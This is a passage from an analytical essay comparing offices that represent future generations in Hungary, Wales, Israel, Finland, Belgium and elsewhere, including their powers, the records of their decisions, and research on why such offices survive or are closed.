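Parliament has been harder to persuade than the Court. In 2019 Bandi proposed stricter rules on environmental liability, including financial guarantees from companies and a public fund for urgent clean-ups, but Parliament had not adopted the proposal by 2023. Such rules might have helped at the bankrupt Giant Mine. In 2020 Parliament improved a groundwater bill after Bandi commented on it, but left some of his objections for the government to settle.

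A deputy also depends on the general commissioner's cooperation. The Forest Act case went ahead because the two agreed. A cautious or partisan commissioner could refuse to file a petition that the deputy wanted, and the public might never hear of it. In a June 2025 open letter, Amnesty International Hungary (2025) wrote that flaws in how Hungary selects the general commissioner had contributed to the office's international downgrading as a human rights institution.

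### Constitutional protection and the 2026 election

Israel's Speaker ended the commission by leaving its only post empty. That would be harder to justify in Hungary, because Article 30 of the Fundamental Law says that a deputy shall defend the interests of future generations. But the article does not list the deputy's powers, which are in Act CXI, so it has preserved the title without protecting the powers that Fülöp had. A party with two thirds of the seats can also rewrite the constitution, as Fidesz did.

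Another party, Péter Magyar's Tisza, won such a majority on 12 April 2026, according to Rajczyk's *Odbudowa debaty publicznej na Węgrzech* (2026). The new government has set out to dismantle the institutional foundations of Fidesz's rule and restore the rule of law, OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026) reports. On election night, Magyar told several senior officials to resign, including the President of the Republic and the president of the Constitutional Court, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026). Parliament then removed the President, Tamás Sulyok, with a one-sentence constitutional amendment that ended his term on 20 July, according to the Polish research institute IEŚ (2026).

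Sulyok's removal could eventually affect the deputy. The President nominates the general commissioner, who nominates the deputies, according to committee minutes of the Hungarian National Assembly from September 2025. Sulyok's nominee, Imre Juhász, was still general commissioner in mid-June 2026, according to Report's *Imre Juhász* (2026).

*Fenntartható Magyarország* (2026), a committee report from the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, finds that the deputy has too little formal authority for the size of the problem. It recommends giving the post its own powers, either within the present system or in an independent office like Fülöp's. These would include the right to enter official proceedings again, mainly to appeal against decisions. The committee is not disinterested, since Bandi is a member, but its recommendation fits the record. The deputies have won cases about what the law says, while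 the committee complains that the authorities who should enforce it are fragmented and short of experts.

### Why the mandate became environmental

An office for future generations could have dealt with pensions, public debt or schools. Védegylet's original plan covered social rights, children's rights and development plans, according to Baranyai's slides from the office's first months. The slides describe what parliament adopted as "a specific environmental ombudsman with no reference to future generations". This is a slight exaggeration, because the law mentioned the quality of life of future generations in connection with local planning. But the commissioner's main duty was to protect the right to a healthy environment, which belongs to living people. The law also required candidates to be outstanding scholars of environmental law or to have ten years' practice in it, so parliament was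 unlikely to choose someone whose main interest was pensions.

Fülöp stretched the mandate where he could. He unsuccessfully criticised the 2010 budget for cutting public transport funding, and persuaded the state to keep paying for the gene banks that preserve the country's crop varieties. The gene banks especially serve future people, who may need plants that nobody grows today. He also started research on how Hungary could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 80 percent by 2050. Even these efforts were mostly environmental, and he told the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development that his approach was "more pragmatic than philosophical". He believed that local communities know their own environmental problems best and can filter out selfish, short-sighted interests. He counted the unborn as members of those communities.

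This is too hopeful. In Páty, near Budapest, the elected assembly itself voted for a golf course, a hotel and at least 1,400 homes, and then rejected the ombudsman's objections. Relying on complaints also meant that his cases were about present problems. Many people complained about noise and smells, and one villager complained about a playground opposite his house. The office sided with the villager because the authorities had mishandled his complaint. A waste store that might leak in 150 years bothers nobody yet, so nobody will complain about it unless an official or a campaigner happens to look into it.

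Act CXI defines "the interests of future generations" in Article 30 as the values in Article P: natural resources, biodiversity and cultural artefacts. Without that definition, the 2011 reform could have widened the mandate, since Article 30 does not mention the environment. The Fundamental Law also limits public debt, which its official notes present partly as protection for later generations, but the deputy's listed tasks do not include policing the limit. The mandate therefore narrowed mainly through legislation, first in 2007 and again in 2011. The office-holders were environmental lawyers with little reason to object, and they mostly accepted the narrower mandate.

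The narrow mandate helped Fülöp and his successors because they could usually cite a pollution limit, a planning rule or a constitutional principle, and had less need than Shoham to say what a good society would look like. But it also meant that no Hungarian official had the job of speaking for future people about pensions or new technology.

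## The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales

Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, about twice as long as Israel's office lasted. Welsh law places duties on public bodies, and the commissioner's job is to advise them and check on them. The commissioner cannot hold up a bill, as Shoham could, or take a polluter to court, as Fülöp could, so Wales is a good test of whether a proxy with very little power of its own can change decisions.

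### The 2015 Act

Wales is part of the United Kingdom but has its own government and parliament, the Senedd, which was called the National Assembly until 2020. The Assembly passed the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*. According to the Caerphilly Observer, Mick Antoniw, a Labour politician who scrutinised the bill at an early stage, recalled that its sponsors first wanted to name it after sustainability but found that nobody could define the word. He thought "future generations" might turn out to be just as vague.

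The Act sets seven goals: a prosperous Wales, a resilient Wales, a healthier Wales, a more equal Wales, a Wales of cohesive communities, a Wales of vibrant culture and thriving Welsh language, and a globally responsible Wales. It briefly describes each one. A resilient Wales, for example, has healthy ecosystems and can adapt to climate change.

Each public body on the Act's list must publish objectives designed to maximise its contribution to every goal, take all reasonable steps to meet them, and report on its progress each year. The list began with ministers, councils, health boards, national parks, fire authorities and a few national institutions such as the National Library. It now has 55 bodies, including the ambulance service and Transport for Wales, according to Minnis's *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (2026).

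A public body must also try to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. To do so, it has to take account of what officials call the five ways of working:

- **Long term:** balancing short-term needs against long-term ones.
- **Prevention:** using resources to stop problems from starting or getting worse.
- **Integration:** considering how its objectives affect the seven goals, one another and the objectives of other bodies.
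- **Collaboration:** working with others who could help.
- **Involvement:** including a representative range of the people concerned.

A duty to "take account of" something is fairly light, and a council that considers the long term but then chooses the short term has probably complied. Caer Smyth of Cardiff University thinks that courts could review whether bodies have followed the five ways of working. But she points out in the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) that these duties concern procedure, not results. Most of the goals also describe a good society for whoever lives in it. The Act therefore serves living and future people together, but has no rule for deciding between them when their interests conflict.

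### What the commissioner can and cannot do

Ministers appoint the commissioner for seven years, after consulting a Senedd committee. They also give the office about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. Derek Walker succeeded Sophie Howe as commissioner in March 2023.

The Act requires the commissioner to "act as a guardian" of future generations' ability to meet their needs. "Guardian" is also a convenient name for any proxy that is an independent public office staffed by experts rather than sitting politicians. Shoham and Fülöp were guardians in this sense.

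Most of the commissioner's work is advice, research and monitoring. Walker's team deals with about 800 requests for help a year. At least a year before each ordinary Senedd election, the commissioner must also publish a report on what public bodies should improve. These bodies must take the report into account when they set or revise their objectives, but they don't have to agree with it.

The commissioner's strongest power is a formal review under section 20 of the Act. The commissioner can examine how well one or more bodies are protecting future generations' ability to meet their needs, demand relevant information from them, and make recommendations. Section 22 requires each body to take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation, unless it has a good reason not to or decides to deal with the matter in another way. The body must publish its response. If it does not follow the recommendation,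 it must give its reasons and explain what it will do instead, if anything.

On paper, bodies must do more than reply to the commissioner's recommendations, but they are under little pressure to follow them because they can always choose another course of action. Walker told the Senedd committee that bodies must respond to his recommendations but are "not required to deliver" on them. In practice, he has the right to a written answer. This is a hard power, though a mild one, and the designers of an AI system could copy it.

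The commissioner cannot block or delay a decision, sue anyone or impose a fine. Walker's deputy, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, divides Welsh commissioners into regulators, champions and promoters. The Welsh Language Commissioner is a regulator who can set and enforce legal standards. The Children's Commissioner is a champion for a group whose rights are usually written down. Brousseau-Navarro classes her own office as a promoter, the weakest type.

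### The M4 relief road

The M4 motorway is often congested around Newport, and governments had been discussing a relief road since the early 1990s. The final plan was for 23 kilometres of new motorway south of the city. It would have crossed the Gwent Levels, a historic landscape of drainage ditches that contains several protected wildlife sites. After a public inquiry that sat for 83 days in 2017 and 2018, the inspector recommended that ministers approve the road. He thought the case for it was "compelling" and that it would be at least sound value for money. He looked at 28 alternatives and saw merit in only one, an extra slip road.

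Howe disagreed. In September 2018, the month the government received the inspector's findings, she published *Transport Fit for Future Generations*. Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019) mentions it in connection with proposals to spend the road's money on other forms of transport. When First Minister Mark Drakeford rejected the road on 4 June 2019, Howe called this a "brave decision".

Drakeford (2019), in *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor Around Newport*, gave two reasons for refusing the road. The Cabinet had decided in April that Wales could not afford it alongside its other projects, so nobody would build it in the foreseeable future, and he could not justify taking people's land for a road that might never be built. He added that he would have refused even if the money had been available, because he gave more weight than the inspector did to the damage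 to the Gwent Levels.

Howe probably had little influence on the decision about money. In 2015 the previous First Minister, Carwyn Jones, had said that the road would cost "nowhere near" £1 billion, but by 2019 the government's estimate was £1.57 billion. The lack of money was enough to stop the road, so it would probably have been cancelled even without a commissioner.

Howe is more likely to have influenced Drakeford's judgment about the environment. He said he had considered the government's well-being objectives, which the Act requires ministers to set, but his list of documents does not include her report. The government had also declared a climate emergency a few weeks earlier, and Friends of the Earth had challenged the plans in court in 2015. Howe may well have helped, but this case has nothing like the court ruling that Fülöp won against the radar on Tubes.

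It is also debatable which decision was better for future people. The inspector expected the government to create so much new habitat that the Levels would eventually be larger and in better condition than before, whereas Drakeford expected permanent harm to the historic landscape. So they disagreed about the long-term effects as well as how much those effects mattered. Although Drakeford's decision left people in Newport with the traffic, Shoham's idea of keeping options open favours it, because a later government can still build a motorway but cannot easily restore an old landscape.

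### A formal review and what came of it

Howe carried out two formal reviews in seven years, and Walker had not carried out any by March 2026. One of Howe's reviews examined how the Welsh Government applied the Act. The government responded with a Continuous Learning and Improvement Plan, a list of actions for its staff.

The plan has lasted. In the Welsh Government's *Annex 1* (2026), ministers promised a new version that would carry over any unfinished actions and add several of Walker's later recommendations, including training on the Act and making prevention a central aim. So the review changed how the government trains its officials and plans its work, but it is harder to find a policy that the review changed.

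The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the Senedd committee it was "unclear" whether the reviews had led to any change. The committee called the reviews effective but did not describe a decision they had changed. Howe said the mere threat of a review had sometimes persuaded a body to act. Her claim is plausible, and Tóth Ambrusné made a similar one about Fülöp's investigations, but outsiders can't easily check it.

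Reviews are also expensive. The office used to save up for them, but Walker says a change in accounting rules stops him from holding reserves. He therefore depends on ministers for the extra money, even for a review of the ministers themselves. The committee called this "unacceptable" and recommended that the Senedd eventually take over appointing and funding the commissioner.

### The evidence after ten years

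The Auditor General for Wales, Adrian Crompton, must examine at least once between elections how each listed body uses the sustainable development principle. His 2025 report, *No time to lose*, found that the Act was influencing long-term planning and some day-to-day decisions. It also found that some bodies had given the Act little or no explicit consideration, that the health service had "some way to go", and that the Act was not producing the "system-wide change that was intended". This is probably the most reliable general assessment, because promoting the Act is not Crompton's job. But it covers how organisations make decisions more than whether future people will be better off, partly because the law limits what he can examine.

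Walker's assessment, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025), was also mixed. Direct carbon emissions fell by 27 percent between 2015 and 2021, but life expectancy got worse and many of the national milestones stagnated or declined. These figures cannot isolate the Act's effect, because Wales also went through Brexit, a pandemic and a sharp rise in the cost of living in the same decade. Howe accepts that it is difficult to prove the Act caused any particular decision.

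Walker made 50 recommendations, 46 of them for the government. Ministers answered in full on 24 March 2026, eleven months after he published the report and shortly before a Senedd election.

| Government's reply | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 6 | Make Wales a "Marmot nation", which means following the epidemiologist Michael Marmot's principles for reducing health inequality |
| Accepted | 12 | Train public servants to understand the Act |
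| Accepted in principle | 12 | Set budgets for several years at a time |
| Considering for the future | 12 | Extend free school meals to everyone up to the age of 16 |
| Not applicable | 3 | Set up a commission on how AI will affect public services |
| Rejected | 1 | Ring-fence money for prevention |

The government rejected only one of the 46 recommendations, but this overstates the report's effect, because some of the "adopted" ones describe things it had already done. It had announced the Marmot commitment a month before Walker's report came out, and it answered a request for a skills plan by pointing to one from 2023.

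Some of the other replies are effectively refusals. Walker asked for the First Minister to be responsible for the Act, and the government accepted this "in principle" while leaving another minister in charge. It also accepted in principle that public bodies should use an agreed definition to map their preventive spending, but would not require them to use the same approach. When he asked public bodies to set their budgets against national well-being indicators, the government replied "not applicable" and said it preferred to give them flexibility.

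The government left the twelve recommendations still under consideration to whoever won the election. Hutt (2026), the minister responsible for the Act, wrote that the next government would consider many of them. This is constitutionally proper, since ministers should not commit their successors to new spending when an election is weeks away. Still, the electoral cycle, one of the problems that proxies are supposed to reduce, had delayed about a quarter of the replies.

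The written answers were still useful because they let anyone read why ministers would not ring-fence money for prevention. Ministers argued that local bodies should control their own budgets, and that prevention is hard to separate out because it should be part of every decision. The government gave much the same answer when Crompton suggested other ways to encourage investment in prevention, although his recommendation did not require ring-fencing. A duty to give reasons works best when somebody reads the reasons and has the standing to complain about them. In this case, the Senedd committee noticed that the answer did not fit the recommendation and asked for a better one.

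### A tick-box exercise?

Antoniw warned that the Act risked becoming a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", and several witnesses told the committee that this had already happened. The campaign group Climate Cymru complained of "tick-box exercises or greenwashing". The Institute of Welsh Affairs described "future-generations washing", in which an organisation uses the Act's language while carrying on as before. Peter Davies, a former sustainability commissioner, said that some bodies comply through a separate process and do their real planning elsewhere.

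Some of the most convincing evidence came from local government. The Act created a public services board in each area, which brings together the council, health board, fire service and environmental regulator to write a local well-being plan. The Vale of Glamorgan Council said that preparing the assessment and the plan takes up nearly half of each five-year cycle. The Welsh Local Government Association reported that public bodies were meeting their reporting requirements but that people often ignored the reports.

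Walker concedes that Wales is "not on track" to reach the seven goals, but says that public bodies are getting better at applying the Act. He also defends the Act's gentle approach, which he thinks encourages innovation and shared responsibility in a way that sanctions would not. In a survey of his stakeholders, nearly 80 percent claimed at least a fairly good understanding of the Act. The committee heard from nearly 350 members of the public and found that most knew little about the Act.

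Hutt told the committee that the government was "not content with the outcomes" but had always expected the change to take about twenty years. She called the lack of legally enforceable rights an "intentional policy choice" and saw no need for stronger enforcement. Twenty years is a reasonable period for judging a law about the long term, but it does not explain why some bodies had barely considered the Act after ten years, since they could have done that in the first year.

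The criticism that the bodies are just ticking boxes is fair to some of them but not to the whole system. Crompton found an effect on daily decisions, so the paperwork can't all have been empty.

Opinion on the remedy was fairly evenly divided. Campaigners wanted enforcement, and Wales Environment Link pointed out that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. The Welsh NHS Confederation, Natural Resources Wales and others preferred collaboration, though they would themselves have been subject to any enforcement. Howe wanted only a narrow new power to go to court when a body failed to comply with a formal review. The researchers Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop cited Israel as a warning against making a commissioner too powerful.

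In March 2026, the committee took a middle course, asking the next government to consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges against decisions that conflict with the Act's principles and goals. It also called for a rapid review of the Act, with draft findings by June 2027 and any changes in place before the 2030 election. Walker, who had also requested a review, welcomed the committee's report in his office's *The people of Wales must help shape the next chapter*.

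Hutt's government had only agreed to consider a review, so the decision passed to the government formed after the May 2026 election. The Act gives the new ministers six months from the election to publish their own well-being objectives, which must take Walker's report into account, and a year to publish a report on likely future trends.

Some public bodies have acted on Walker's recommendations. All 13 public services boards are now working on climate risk assessments, up from half before his report, according to the Commissioner's *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026). Another 32 bodies have committed to mapping their preventive spending, although his office has so far worked on this with only five. These are Walker's own figures, and a risk assessment protects people only if someone acts on it. But the change on climate risk is specific, followed a specific recommendation, and should benefit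 people who do not exist yet.

### What future generations need

Walker also has to decide what future people need. In the foreword to his 2025 report, he asked politicians to explain how they would reverse nature loss, cut carbon emissions, relieve poverty, reduce inequality, prevent ill health, repair the food system and protect culture. Nearly any future person would want a stable climate, living ecosystems, good health, enough to eat and freedom from poverty. These aims are close to the minimum that Thompson considered safe to assume. Equality and culture are less certain, because people who value both still disagree about how much equality they want and which culture deserves protection.

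The report then turns these aims into eleven "calls to action". Three are for the authorities to involve the public more, simplify their partnerships and review the Act. Few people would object to these three, but people in 2100 are unlikely to care much about them, so the other eight are more revealing.

| Call to action | What nearly any future person would share | What living people may dispute |
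|---|---|---|
| Plan for the next 50 years as well as the next five | A wish for governments that think ahead | Very little |
| Favour actions with several benefits, such as restoring nature to improve health | A wish for those benefits | Little, until two aims conflict |
| Help public bodies attract private finance for nature and net zero | A wish for healthy nature and a stable climate | Whether private investors should profit from this work |
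| Write a national food plan | A need for enough healthy food | How much of it should be local |
| Ring-fence money for prevention | A wish to avoid preventable disease | How far ministers should restrict local budgets |
| Get every public body to plan for paying the Real Living Wage, a voluntary rate above the legal minimum | A wish to avoid poverty | Whether higher pay is the best remedy, and who should fund it |
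| Pass a Culture Bill | Some kind of cultural life | Which culture to support, and whether to require it by law |
| Increase funding for public services every year | A need for services that work | How much to tax and spend |

Nearly everyone would agree with the first two calls as they stand. In the other six, Walker starts with something future people would almost certainly want and adds a policy that living people can reasonably oppose. For example, on the only call the government rejected outright, ministers agreed with him about prevention but disagreed about ring-fencing.

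Several of these policies, such as the Real Living Wage and free school meals, would also mainly help people who are already alive. The Senedd committee likewise treated living people as future generations when it thanked children in its focus groups for "representing the views and frustrations of future generations". People born in 2090 may not share those children's views.

A disputed policy can still be a good one. Elected politicians, not Walker, wrote equality, decent work, culture and the Welsh language into the Act, so he has a better answer than Shoham did to the complaint that a commissioner imposes personal values. But that mandate came from the Assembly of 2015, not from future people. If a proxy advances an aim in their name that does not follow from their interests, the aim is part of the proxy's own agenda, even if a parliament supplied it. A call for higher public spending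 sounds less partisan from a Future Generations Commissioner than from a political party, although the arguments for and against it are the same.

The Welsh language is the hardest case. Walker recommended that public bodies use more Welsh at work, and the government accepted. If Welsh thrives, many people in 2150 will have grown up speaking it and will be glad it survived, but if it dies out, most will speak only English and may hardly miss it. Today's policy will help shape what those people value, so a proxy cannot settle the question by asking what they would want. Shoham's approach is more helpful because people can stop speaking Welsh whenever they like, but would find it very hard to revive once it had died out.

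## Power and survival across twenty-five bodies

Israel and Hungary each got rid of a powerful office within six years, while the weaker Welsh commissioner is well into a second term. This suggests that more powerful offices are less likely to survive, but three countries are too few to show much on their own.

Rose looked for similar bodies in all 84 countries and territories that the American organisation Freedom House rated "free" in 2022. He found 25 proxies in 17 countries, and 16 of them still existed. Most of the 25 are European. The first four date from 1993, the year after the UN summit on sustainable development in Rio de Janeiro. As far as Rose knows, the United States, Australia, Italy, Spain and Poland have never had one at national level. He relied on sources in English, French and German, and left out regional bodies except in Wales, so there may be others.

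### Survival by type

Rose sorts the proxies by who may sit on them. Guardians consist of independent experts. Internal bodies consist of politicians or officials who do this work alongside their usual jobs. Stakeholder councils bring together employers, unions, campaign groups and other organised interests.

| Type | Found | Still existing | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent guardian | 9 | 4 | Wales, Canada, Malta, Hungary's deputy |
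| Internal body | 6 | 4 | Finland's Committee for the Future |
| Stakeholder council | 10 | 8 | Belgium's Federal Council for Sustainable Development |

Guardians have the worst survival record, but the difference is less reliable than it looks. Hungary's ombudsman and the Welsh Commissioner for Sustainable Futures, two of the five guardians that did not survive, had successors that Rose counts separately. The Welsh post was only a stopgap between 2011 and the creation of the present office. The numbers are also small. If the twelve survivors were drawn at random from the nineteen guardians and councils, four or fewer would be guardians about 13 percent of the time.

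Four of the nine closures came in 2011, in Hungary, Ireland, Malta and the United Kingdom. Budget cuts were part of the argument for closing the British body, so some of these closures may have resulted from the financial crisis rather than from how the bodies were designed.

### Politicians as proxies

Finland's Committee for the Future, which dates from 1993, is one of the two oldest surviving bodies. Its members are sitting MPs. Its main task is to respond to the Report on the Future, which the government presents once each parliamentary term on subjects such as sustainable growth or the changing population. The committee also assesses new technologies, sends statements to other committees and chooses long-term topics of its own. It usually looks 20 to 50 years ahead. It takes no part in routine law-making, so it cannot amend or delay a bill.

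This arrangement avoids the complaint Levin made in Israel about an unelected official's right to speak, because the committee's members are elected. But they face the same voters as their colleagues, and a thoughtful report about 2060 need not affect how they vote on next year's budget. In a report for International IDEA, Averchenkova and colleagues credit the committee with stimulating debate about the long-term effects of policy, but they do not name a decision it changed. They also argue that such committees do best when they stay away from daily legislation and attract criticism when they intervene in decisions, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a proxy to change those decisions.

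Germany's parliament has had a similar body, the Parliamentary Advisory Council on Sustainable Development, since 2004. It is slightly more involved in law-making, since it checks whether the government has assessed how draft laws would affect sustainability. Rose cites a study by Lucy Kinski and Kerry Whiteside in which the council's members said they saw themselves as representatives of future generations.

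Bodies made up of politicians can also be short-lived. Averchenkova and colleagues list 19 parliamentary bodies for the future, of which 15 are still active. A committee in Argentina's Senate began and ended in 2019, and one in Brazil's ended in 2023 after ten years. Both closed after the parliamentary majority changed or their main sponsor moved on. Survival rates also depend partly on how bodies are counted. Averchenkova and colleagues treat Hungary's ombudsman and the deputy as a single body that has existed since 2007, whereas Rose counts one closure and one new body.

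### Belgium's duty to give reasons

Belgium's Federal Council for Sustainable Development has existed since 1997. It has 24 voting members, including six from employers' associations, six from unions, three each from environmental and development groups, and two from youth organisations. Another 50 members, including the King, scientists and representatives of every ministry, have no vote. The council can make recommendations at the government's request or on its own initiative. It made 15 in 2022, on subjects including pesticides and labelling products by how easy they are to repair.

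If the Belgian government does not follow a recommendation from its council, it has to state its reasons. Luxembourg has a very similar council, but its government has no such duty. The Belgian duty resembles the Welsh one but is easier to invoke, because it applies to ordinary recommendations and does not require a formal review. Still, a government can satisfy the duty with a weak reason, as some Welsh replies showed.

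Rose found hard power in only four of the 25 proxies, including Hungary's ombudsman, Israel's commissioner and the Welsh commissioner. The fourth is presumably the Belgian council, since Rose gives a duty to justify refusals as an example of such power. Averchenkova and colleagues write that only the Welsh commissioner still has hard power, but they seem to have overlooked Belgium.

The council's membership probably helps to protect it, because a minister who closed it would annoy both employers and unions. But the membership also makes the council an odd proxy for future generations, since employers and unions hold half the votes and both have living members to look after. A recommendation that passes may be good for future people, but it is also a bargain between existing groups.

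### An index of formal power

In a second study, Rose compared eight guardians, leaving out the Welsh stopgap. He scored each one on an index with a maximum of 21 points:

formal power = instruments (0–9) + hard power (0–1) + stages (0–5) + branches (0–3) + legal basis (0–3)

The nine instruments are outreach, advice, independent recommendations, monitoring, proposing laws, a suspensive veto, handling complaints, access to undisclosed information, and the right to sue. Each earns one point, and a guardian gets another point if any of its instruments counts as hard power. The policy stages are agenda-setting, drafting, adoption, implementation and evaluation. The branches are parliament, government and the courts. A guardian's legal basis earns one point if it is secondary law, such as a government order, two if it is an act of parliament, and three if it is the constitution. Having no legal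 basis earns no points.

Hungary's ombudsman scored 19 out of 21, missing two points because it had no suspensive veto and no part in adopting laws. Israel's commissioner was the only guardian with either power.

| Guardian | Years | Score | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary's ombudsman | 2008–2011 | 19 | Parliament replaced the office with a deputy |
| Israel's commissioner | 2001–2006 | 15 | The Speaker left the post empty |
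| Hungary's deputy | Since 2012 | 13 | Active |
| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | Since 2016 | 12 | Active |
| Canada's Commissioner for the Environment and Sustainable Development | Since the mid-1990s | Below Wales | Active |
| Malta's Guardian of Future Generations | Since 2012 | Near the bottom | Active |
| UK Sustainable Development Commission | 2000–2011 | Level with Malta | The government closed it |
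| France's Council for the Rights of Future Generations | 1993–1995 | 6 | The government left the seats empty |

The guardians with the most power and those with the least no longer exist, while most of those in between have survived. Rose concludes that a guardian is most likely to last with a moderate amount of power.

The evidence for the highest-scoring bodies is fairly good, because politicians in Israel openly complained about the commissioner's interference and Hungary's parliament took away powers that it gave to nobody else. The evidence is weaker for the lowest-scoring bodies. The British commission had the same score as Malta's guardian, which still exists. The British commission also had 60 staff, about twice as many as the Welsh commissioner, but Rose left staff and money out of the index because they are hard to compare between countries.

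The British and French bodies were also the only two of the eight not based on an act of parliament. A government can usually revoke its own order more easily than it can repeal an act, so their weak legal basis may explain their closure better than their lack of powers. The index can't separate these explanations because it adds together legal protection, which should help a guardian survive, and powers that may provoke politicians into abolishing it.

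France's council had only two instruments, both soft. Its president resigned in protest when the government decided to test nuclear weapons, and the government never filled the council's seats again. Malta's guardian has five commissioners from different parts of society. They also resigned, because their budget was too small to work with, but the government responded with more money and staff. A weak guardian has few ways to protest apart from resigning, and whether that works depends on how much the government minds.

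### Would a short-sighted democracy create a strong guardian?

The philosopher Michael Kates argues that if a democracy neglects future people, its politicians have no motive to create an office that would stop the neglect, and that if they had such a motive, they would hardly need the office. He calls this the bootstrap objection, because the democracy would have to pull itself up by its own bootstraps. Karsten Klint Jensen makes a similar argument. Kates thinks the problem could be avoided by changing politicians' incentives first, for example by abolishing the filibuster, the rule that lets a minority block bills in the US Senate.

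Rose tested the objection on Hungary's ombudsman, Israel's commissioner and the Welsh commissioner, the guardians that have both an act of parliament and at least one hard power. He then checked each country for five conditions that should make a strong guardian easier to create: few governing parties, institutions that are easy to change, high economic growth, low unemployment, and a population that values things like self-expression and the environment above material security. Wales clearly met four of the five. Hungary met one and Israel none, yet they created the two strongest guardians of all.

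So the objection is wrong if it means that strong guardians are impossible. The evidence also counts against the milder claim that they need unusually good conditions. But Rose's conditions measure politicians' room to act more than their concern for the future. He also points out that nobody knows how many attempts failed. Hungary's campaigners needed three attempts, and Israel's coalition agreed to much less than Lapid wanted. Politicians may often give advocates less than they ask for, or nothing.

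Short-sightedness might even help to create a strong guardian. When politicians vote for the office, it makes them look responsible and has almost no downside for them. A few years later it may delay somebody's bill, but a short-sighted politician gives little thought to that. This would fit the near-empty committee room in which Israel's bill began, though it is only a guess about what members were thinking.

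### Do strong guardians last?

Several scholars, including Jonathan Boston, Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, expect elected politicians to see a strong guardian as illegitimate and abolish it once it gets in their way. Rose calls this the inverted bootstrap objection. Two of the three strong guardians no longer exist, compared with two of the five weak ones.

Those figures are very weak evidence. Four of the eight guardians closed, so three picked at random would include at least two closed ones half the time. Most of the support for the objection comes from Israel and Hungary, and even in Hungary the government may have wanted to simplify the system as well as reduce criticism from it.

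The kind of power a body has may affect its survival more than the amount. Hungary's ombudsman could take people to court and Israel's commissioner could delay a bill, and neither office still exists. The Welsh commissioner and the Belgian council can only make a government explain itself, and both still exist. Four bodies are too few to establish a rule, but the link is plausible, because a lawsuit or a delay can stop a minister's project, while a written answer takes an official an afternoon.

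The usual advice on how to protect a guardian has a mixed record. The ombudsman lost powers despite having a place in the constitution, and broad cross-party support at the start did not save the Hungarian or Israeli office. The seven experts Averchenkova and colleagues interviewed in 2026 named cross-party support more often than any other source of protection. That support would have to last, because all four guardians closed around the time of a change of government.

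Rose suggests that guardians and politicians should depend on each other to a balanced degree. All the surviving bodies fit this description, but Rose already knew which ones had survived when he wrote it. The British and French bodies depended heavily on their governments, and the Israeli and Hungarian ones were very independent. It is hard to say in advance where the balance lies.

### What the index can't show about influence

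Rose says the index measures what a guardian may do, not what it achieves. A point for running public events counts as much as a point for the right to sue. Hungary's deputy scores one point more than the Welsh commissioner entirely because of the Hungarian constitution. Without the points for legal basis, both would score ten. Of the two, only the Welsh commissioner has a hard power, while the deputy needs a superior's help to petition the Constitutional Court. Rose warns against reading much into such small differences.

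The index also doesn't record whether bodies use their powers. Fülöp and Shoham seldom used their strongest ones. A guardian with no hard power could still have a lot of influence if ministers listened to it. To find out how much influence a body had, researchers would have to follow particular decisions and talk to the people who made them, as Rose recommends.

Survival is a poor substitute for this kind of evidence. A body may last because it is useful or because nobody objects to it. The abolished guardians lasted 5.5 years on average, while one expert told Averchenkova and colleagues that the Welsh commissioner's impact took at least eight years to become measurable. If that is typical, most of the abolished guardians closed before anyone could have measured their impact.

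### What the public says it wants

Politicians close these bodies, but their voters may disagree with the closures. For *Potential Institutions for Future Generations*, Fairbrother (2024) surveyed 1,000 people in each of Brazil, India, Italy, Nigeria, Sweden and the United States. He described ten possible institutions and asked how strongly people supported or opposed each.

The most popular idea was a publicly funded council of experts to analyse how government actions affect future generations. It came first in every country except the United States, where it came fourth. People also liked reserving seats in parliament for members under 35 and requiring parliament to debate a law's effects on future generations before passing it. Letting people sue the government on behalf of future generations was among the three most popular ideas in four countries, but it was much less popular in Sweden.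 Fairbrother suggests that people who distrust their politicians may see the courts as a check on them.

Two ideas did badly everywhere. One was lowering the voting age to 15, though everyone in the sample was at least 18 and had nothing to gain from it. The other was making future generations pay for programmes that mostly benefit them, which some economists favour as a way to fund climate policy without asking living people for sacrifices.

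Supporters of these institutions were concentrated on the left only in Sweden and, to a lesser extent, Italy. In the United States, people on the right were more favourable, perhaps because American conservatives often describe public debt as a burden on future generations. People who trusted existing institutions were generally more supportive, which is awkward because distrust of politicians is one reason for wanting a proxy.

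The answers probably overstate how much people would accept. Fairbrother asked for an initial response to short descriptions, most of which mentioned no cost. He told a random group that better representation would probably mean paying more. This had no detectable effect, but he accepts that one sentence may have been too weak a test. The respondents were paid members of online panels, and those in India and Nigeria were younger, more urban and better educated than those countries' populations. Still, the survey suggests that hostility to strong guardians comes more from politicians than from the public. The right to sue, which no surviving guardian has, was popular in most of the countries.

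### Newer bodies

In their June 2026 report, Averchenkova and colleagues draw much of their advice from what happened to the older offices. They recommend an act of parliament, several members instead of a single commissioner, a small budget that grows over time, and a duty on the government to respond to recommendations. Few of the newer bodies have all of these.

The UN's member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. They also "took note" of Secretary-General António Guterres's proposal for a Special Envoy for Future Generations, without committing to fund the post. Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, recalls that a senior UN official soon afterwards promised that an envoy would be appointed within weeks. In June 2025, the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post. Officials have drafted terms of reference, but the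 appointment is "temporarily on hold", according to *Paragraph 32(a)*, a UN web page that tracks progress on the declaration.

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by 19 November the Security Council had voted eight times without agreeing on a successor. The envoy will therefore need a new champion, preferably before the General Assembly reviews the declaration in 2028. The UN is short of money generally, but this is still close to what Kates would predict, because governments endorsed the principle and then would not fund one official to defend it.

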